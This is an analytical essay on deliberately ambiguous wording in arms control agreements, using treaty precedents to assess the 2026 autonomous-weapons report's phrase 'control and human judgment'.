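The United States and Norway both accepted the phrase "control and human judgment" in September 2026 without agreeing on whether the control has to be human. Three days before the group adopted its report, Ukraine's delegate suggested that leaving such questions open might be sensible. He said that the group had not entirely defined control or judgment and that "an absence of a definition can be a deliberate strategy", according to the United Nations transcript.

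Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for leaving wording open on purpose so that governments that disagree can accept the same text. Arms control negotiators have done this for decades, so there is some evidence on when it works.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, generality and silence

Wording can leave a question open in at least four ways.

| Wording | What it leaves open | Example from the 2026 drafts |
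|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | which of several incompatible meanings applies | "human judgement and control", if a reader can't tell whether the control must be human |
| Vague | where the boundary lies | the ability to switch a weapon off in time |
| General | how one rule applies to very different cases | limits on types of targets, which could be radars or people |
| Silent | the whole question, because there is no rule | how many attacks a weapon may make by itself, after the chair deleted that limit in August |

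In *Diplomatic Ambiguity* (2005), Dražen Pehar calls a phrase ambiguous only if readers know its possible meanings, those meanings are incompatible, and readers can't tell which one applies. Some ambiguities are grammatical because readers can group the words in different ways, as with "human judgement and control".

The chair removed that ambiguity when he reversed the phrase, but "control and human judgment" does not specify who or what exercises the control. Unless the surrounding text does, the wording is now silent on the point, and lawyers treat silence differently from ambiguity. They argue over which meaning of an ambiguous phrase is correct. When a text is silent, a government can invoke an old principle of international law that restrictions on a state's freedom cannot be presumed, which tends to favour whoever wants to use the weapon.

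Diplomats loosely call all four kinds of wording "constructive ambiguity", provided the drafters left the question open knowingly. Often the ambiguity is accidental, which Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considers almost inevitable when delegates have to resolve complex disputes in very little time.

### One text, two readings

Suppose one government wants someone to watch an autonomous air-base gun whenever it is on, and another wants its officers to be free to leave it unattended. Their negotiators agree that such guns must stay "under control". Both governments sign and tell their parliaments that they got what they wanted, but they give their officers different orders. They have left their disagreement to the people who apply the rule, and it may return if a gun kills a hang-glider pilot and lawyers have to decide what "under control" meant.

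Byers found this pattern in Security Council Resolution 1441, which the Council approved unanimously in November 2002. The resolution declared Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions and warned of "serious consequences". American and British lawyers argued that a material breach revived the permission to use force that the Council had given in 1990. Their opponents replied that the Council had not used its customary phrase for authorising war, "all necessary means". The resolution also said that the Council would meet to "consider" the situation if inspectors reported that Iraq had failed to comply, and the British government stressed that members had not adopted a proposal requiring the Council to decide what to do.

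Byers thinks the Council's members almost certainly knew both readings were available. Opponents of the war had a reason to accept the ambiguity. The United States seemed determined to act, and might otherwise have relied on a broad new right of pre-emptive self-defence, which would have damaged the general rules on the use of force more than a doubtful reading of one resolution. Byers says the ambiguity "de-legalized" the dispute and left it to politics. After the invasion, the Council worded its next resolutions on Iraq much more tightly, which made the same ambiguity harder to use again.

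Many diplomats and scholars believe that open wording favours the stronger or less scrupulous party, because the stronger side can act on its own reading while the weaker side can only protest. Pehar cites the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied conflict and made this argument about the 1993 Oslo accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Pehar finds this view incomplete, because ambiguity can also help mediate between enemies. But Pehar argues in *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?* that the parties can be sure of eliminating an ambiguity only by building shared beliefs.

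Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, studied what happens after an ambiguous treaty is signed, using the 1994 water agreement between Israel and Jordan, which did not settle how the two countries should share water in a drought. A companion study, *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that some of the agreement's ambiguities helped defuse opposition because each government could present the treaty differently at home. But when politics and the water supply were both unstable, the two sides no longer saw clarifying the text as a question of water alone, and clarifying it became far more difficult. Fischhendler found that this difficulty does not rise steadily, and that past a certain threshold a disagreement over wording can turn into a conflict very quickly.

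### Lasers and heavy missiles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article V banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Defences then consisted of radar-guided interceptor missiles, but the negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace them. They therefore agreed, in a paragraph printed in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), that the two governments would discuss specific limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles".

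For thirteen years, American governments took Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to ban testing a laser in orbit. On this narrow reading, an ABM system was anything that could counter strategic missiles in flight, and Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, dealt only with lasers at fixed sites on land. In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop defences in space, announced a broader reading. Under this reading, Article V covered only 1972 technology, so the United States could test a laser in orbit and needed Soviet agreement only to deploy it.

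Koplow's *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (1989) records that most of the senior American negotiators of 1972 rejected the new reading, as did the Soviet government and former President Nixon, who had signed the treaty. Paul Nitze was the only negotiator to endorse it, and the only one then working for Reagan. Supporters replied that Soviet negotiators had repeatedly declined to ban future types of system. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* called the text "at best ambiguous".

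The negotiators' testimony suggests that they did not leave this question open on purpose. A later government found the ambiguity when it stood to gain from it. It gained little, because it promised to observe the narrow reading as a matter of policy and Congress funded only tests that complied with that reading. In July 1993 the Clinton administration declared the narrow reading correct (Malamud 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*). No court or joint body ever ruled on the question, although the treaty had a consultative commission for ambiguous situations. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

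A second dispute from the same talks concerned the word "heavy". An interim agreement signed on the same day banned new launchers for heavy missiles, but the Soviet delegation refused to define the term. The American delegation had proposed a dividing line of 70 cubic metres, but eventually issued a unilateral statement that it would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, called the statement a "safeguard".

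The Soviet Union soon tested the SS-19, which was larger than any light missile and smaller than the existing heavy ones. Members of Congress felt misled, but American officials had to concede that there was no violation, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition. The two governments finally agreed on a definition in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which classed the SS-19 as light but never entered into force.

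### The right to peaceful nuclear energy

Article IV of the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) protects the "inalienable right" of its parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It does not mention uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law journal article, finds that the drafters knew about enrichment and consciously left the word out.

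Goodman (2026) recounts in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that several countries proposed amendments spelling out rights to fuel technology, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States told other delegations, and later its own Senate, that the treaty would not prohibit enrichment under international inspection. Permission is weaker than a right, however, because a state with only permission would have no grounds to complain if suppliers refused to sell it the technology, and would have to find its own.

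In 1968, the ambiguity in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries that hoped to enrich uranium keep the option and let suppliers keep their freedom to refuse exports. No country has since relied on the enrichment option more than Iran. In 2005 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. The Security Council then imposed sanctions under its own powers, without interpreting Article IV. The 2015 nuclear deal temporarily capped Iranian enrichment but did not settle what the treaty allows.

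The argument continues almost sixty years after the treaty opened for signature. In May 2026 an American representative told the treaty's review conference that there was no "inalienable right" to enrich uranium, according to an opinion piece on Energy Central. The conference ended in deadlock over Iran (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). In December Iran's mission in Vienna insisted that no binding instrument limits enrichment to 3 percent, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment*, 2026).

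Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for thirty years, calls such debates "both bitter and pointless". In his view, whether a programme is lawful depends on the treaty's firmer articles, which ban nuclear weapons and require inspections. He also observes that wording on these rights can now win consensus only if it repeats the treaty without elaboration. The 1968 compromise has become very hard to change, even for governments that dislike it.

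### Tear gas and law enforcement

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of poisonous "or other gases". Most countries thought this covered tear gas, but the American government disagreed. In 1974 Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, offered the Senate a compromise. The United States would keep its legal interpretation but, as a matter of policy, would not use tear gas first in war, except in cases such as rescue missions. The Senate committee asked, in a question quoted by Koplow, what would stop a later president from widening the exceptions. Iklé answered that there was "no formal legal impediment", although the political repercussions could be extremely grave.

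The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 settled part of the dispute. It bans riot-control agents "as a method of warfare" but allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It does not define law enforcement, which left open whether soldiers abroad, for example in a prison camp, could count as enforcing the law, and whether the exception covered chemicals stronger than tear gas.

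Police forces gained from the exception, as did the United States, which kept its own list of permitted military uses, but Russia gained more. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol related to the anaesthetic fentanyl. Around 130 hostages died, but Russia could present the operation as law enforcement.

Nineteen years later, in December 2021, the convention's members decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. The decision resolved part of the ambiguity. Russia voted against it and can still dispute the meaning, because a majority vote does not prove that all the parties agree. But a government that repeated the Moscow operation would find it harder to claim that the question was open.

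The ban on chemical warfare also kept some of its force despite the exception. When Ukraine accused Russia of dropping tear gas on trenches, Russia denied it rather than claiming that its soldiers were enforcing the law.

### When open wording helped

Open wording did the least harm when every party knew about it. Members of the Security Council in 2002 and negotiators of the NPT understood what they were leaving out. Senators who trusted Kissinger's "safeguard" did not know the wording was open, and the SS-19 angered them more than its size alone might explain. In RealClearWorld's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (2018), the analyst Mikhail Troitskiy says ambiguity can serve the common good if all sides consent to it and keep it moderate. The Geneva talks meet these conditions fairly well, at least among diplomats. Anyone who sat through the debate of 1 September could tell that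 Israel and Pakistan meant different things by "control".

Having a firm rule next to the open one also helped. Inspectors can check whether uranium has gone missing without deciding what Article IV means. The Geneva report also has a firm rule, a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, but it apparently does not phrase the measures for exercising control as duties.

Some disputes over treaty wording ended because an institution had the power to settle them. Congress controlled the money for missile defence tests, and the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could vote. The CCW has no court and decides by consensus, so a state accused of misreading a future protocol could block any decision against it.

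Fischhendler's finding about unstable conditions is the most worrying one for autonomous weapons. A vague rule on control might cause little trouble while most of these weapons shoot at missiles, but software is improving quickly and armies are using more of it in war. If an autonomous weapon shot down an airliner, the governments involved would have to argue about what "control" means at the same time as compensation, blame and perhaps retaliation.

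### How lawyers would read the phrase in a treaty

The September report is not a treaty, so the rules of treaty interpretation in Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties do not yet apply to it. They would apply if negotiators copied the report's wording into a binding protocol. The United States and Türkiye have not ratified the convention, but the International Court of Justice treats both articles as customary law.

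Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of its object and purpose. The context includes the rest of the text, any related agreement that all the parties made when concluding the treaty, and any document that some parties made at that time and the others accepted as related to it. Lawyers also take account of later agreements about the treaty's interpretation and of later practice that shows the parties agree on its meaning. Article 32 lets them consult the drafting history to confirm that meaning, or to find one when Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure or leads to an absurd result.

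Suppose a protocol required "control and human judgment", and the officer set the gun's limits, switched it on and left. The ordinary meaning of "control" would not decide the case, because it covers both setting limits and being able to intervene. The context might favour the officer, since the drafters put "human" before only one of the nouns. If the protocol's purpose was to protect civilians, that would favour the pilot's family. Later practice could favour the officer if many armies left such guns unattended and the other parties accepted it.

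A judge who was still unsure would turn to the drafting history and find that Norway and Israel had explained the phrase in opposite ways, which would only confirm that governments disagreed.

Translation could add another difficulty. The CCW's treaty texts are equally authentic in six languages, and the French *contrôle* can mean mere checking. In 1967 the Security Council called for Israel's withdrawal "from territories" in English and "des territoires" in French, and the French can mean all of them. Byers quotes a French legal adviser who recalled that some delegates would accept only one of the two versions. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, lawyers must look for the meaning that best reconciles the languages.

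Türkiye's statement of 4 September would have a limited effect on this ambiguity. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate denied that "control and human judgment" sets a new legal standard and accepted the text as a "technical reference". She asked for the statement to appear on the convention's website, and the chair agreed.

No other government objected that evening, but under the International Law Commission's 2011 guide on reservations, silence alone does not amount to approval of another state's interpretation. Because the statement concerned a report rather than the conclusion of a treaty, it would probably count only as drafting history. If Türkiye repeated it on joining a protocol, it would still not bind other states, just as the American definition of a heavy missile did not bind the Soviet Union. Koplow notes that critics came to see such statements as a guide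 to future disputes.

The statement is more useful as a defence against customary law. Türkiye said that accepting the text did not mean admitting that its rules already bind every state. A court looking for evidence of custom would have to take that into account.

Even this statement, which was meant to clarify an ambiguity, can be read in two ways. The ICRC could agree that "control and human judgment" adds nothing to IHL, because it believes that IHL already requires control over a weapon's effects. But Türkiye means that the phrase adds no legal duty of control.

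Aurel Sari's analysis for EJIL: Talk! in October 2026, subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", shows the same problem in the definition of the weapon. The chair told delegates that components "operating together" meant the same as the functionally integrated components of earlier drafts. Sari doubts this. For example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was clearly not part of the weapon under the old wording, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording it might be, and a state might then have to review its legality.

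In a treaty dispute, one lawyer would argue that the drafters changed the meaning when they changed the words, and the other would quote the chair. Article 31 gives the first lawyer the advantage, because the ordinary meaning of the text comes before the drafting history. Sari calls the formula a mixed success and expects the open questions to return in future negotiations.

These rules may help to explain why the American delegation fought so hard over word order, since a government that expects others to read a text closely has good reason to worry about where an adjective is placed. At the conference that drafted the Vienna Convention, the United States proposed a looser approach that gave more weight to the parties' common will as it developed. Byers reports that the other delegations overwhelmingly rejected it.

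### The case for one vague phrase, and the case against

The best argument for the vague phrase is that a precise one would probably have been worse for supporters of human control. Under consensus, any definition would have needed the agreement of the United States, Israel and Russia, which were very unlikely to accept Norway's. An agreed definition might have stated that settings made before activation are always enough. "Control and human judgment" lets any government apply the stricter reading to its own forces, and lets negotiators pursue that reading later, when they may have more success.

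The phrase also keeps the governments with the most advanced weapons supporting a common text. Byers quotes the legal scholar Richard Bilder's argument that even an ambiguous agreement can establish habits and institutions that may lead to a more genuine one, whereas positions may harden if everyone waits.

The first argument against deliberate ambiguity is that armed forces will decide for themselves what "control" requires in the years before any court hears a case, and those with the most autonomous weapons will decide most often. The NPT's history also suggests that a formula adopted as a stopgap can last for decades because nobody can agree on a replacement.

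Ukraine's delegate took a position between the two. He accepted open terms only if the group chose them "with our eyes open" and kept the draft's criteria for control, and he warned that "certain actors" could exploit a missing definition to violate IHL. Ukraine has faced this problem before. In 1994 it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for the Budapest Memorandum. *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28* (Soldatenko, 2023) describes the memorandum as purposefully ambiguous. The English text offers security "assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that also means "guarantees". Russia invaded despite the memorandum, and Ukraine's partners did not consider themselves bound to fight.

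The Ukrainian approach fits the precedents best. Leaving the noun open does limited damage if the text also sets a clear duty, such as a maximum running time for the gun or a requirement that someone be able to stop it. The September text seems to have left open both the noun and the strength of the accompanying measures, which is more ambiguity than the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed alongside their central bans.

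Negotiators could also agree to reopen the question on a fixed date. In the 1990s, members of the World Trade Organization adopted a contradictory rule on patents for plants and promised to review it after four years. Byers doubts that such a review is neutral, because people read a disputed sentence in light of the whole agreement's purpose, and the agreement containing the plant rule exists to protect intellectual property. A protocol on autonomous weapons that declared the protection of civilians to be its purpose would favor supporters of human control in any later dispute over the phrase, while one that declared only that existing law applies would favor Türkiye and the United States.
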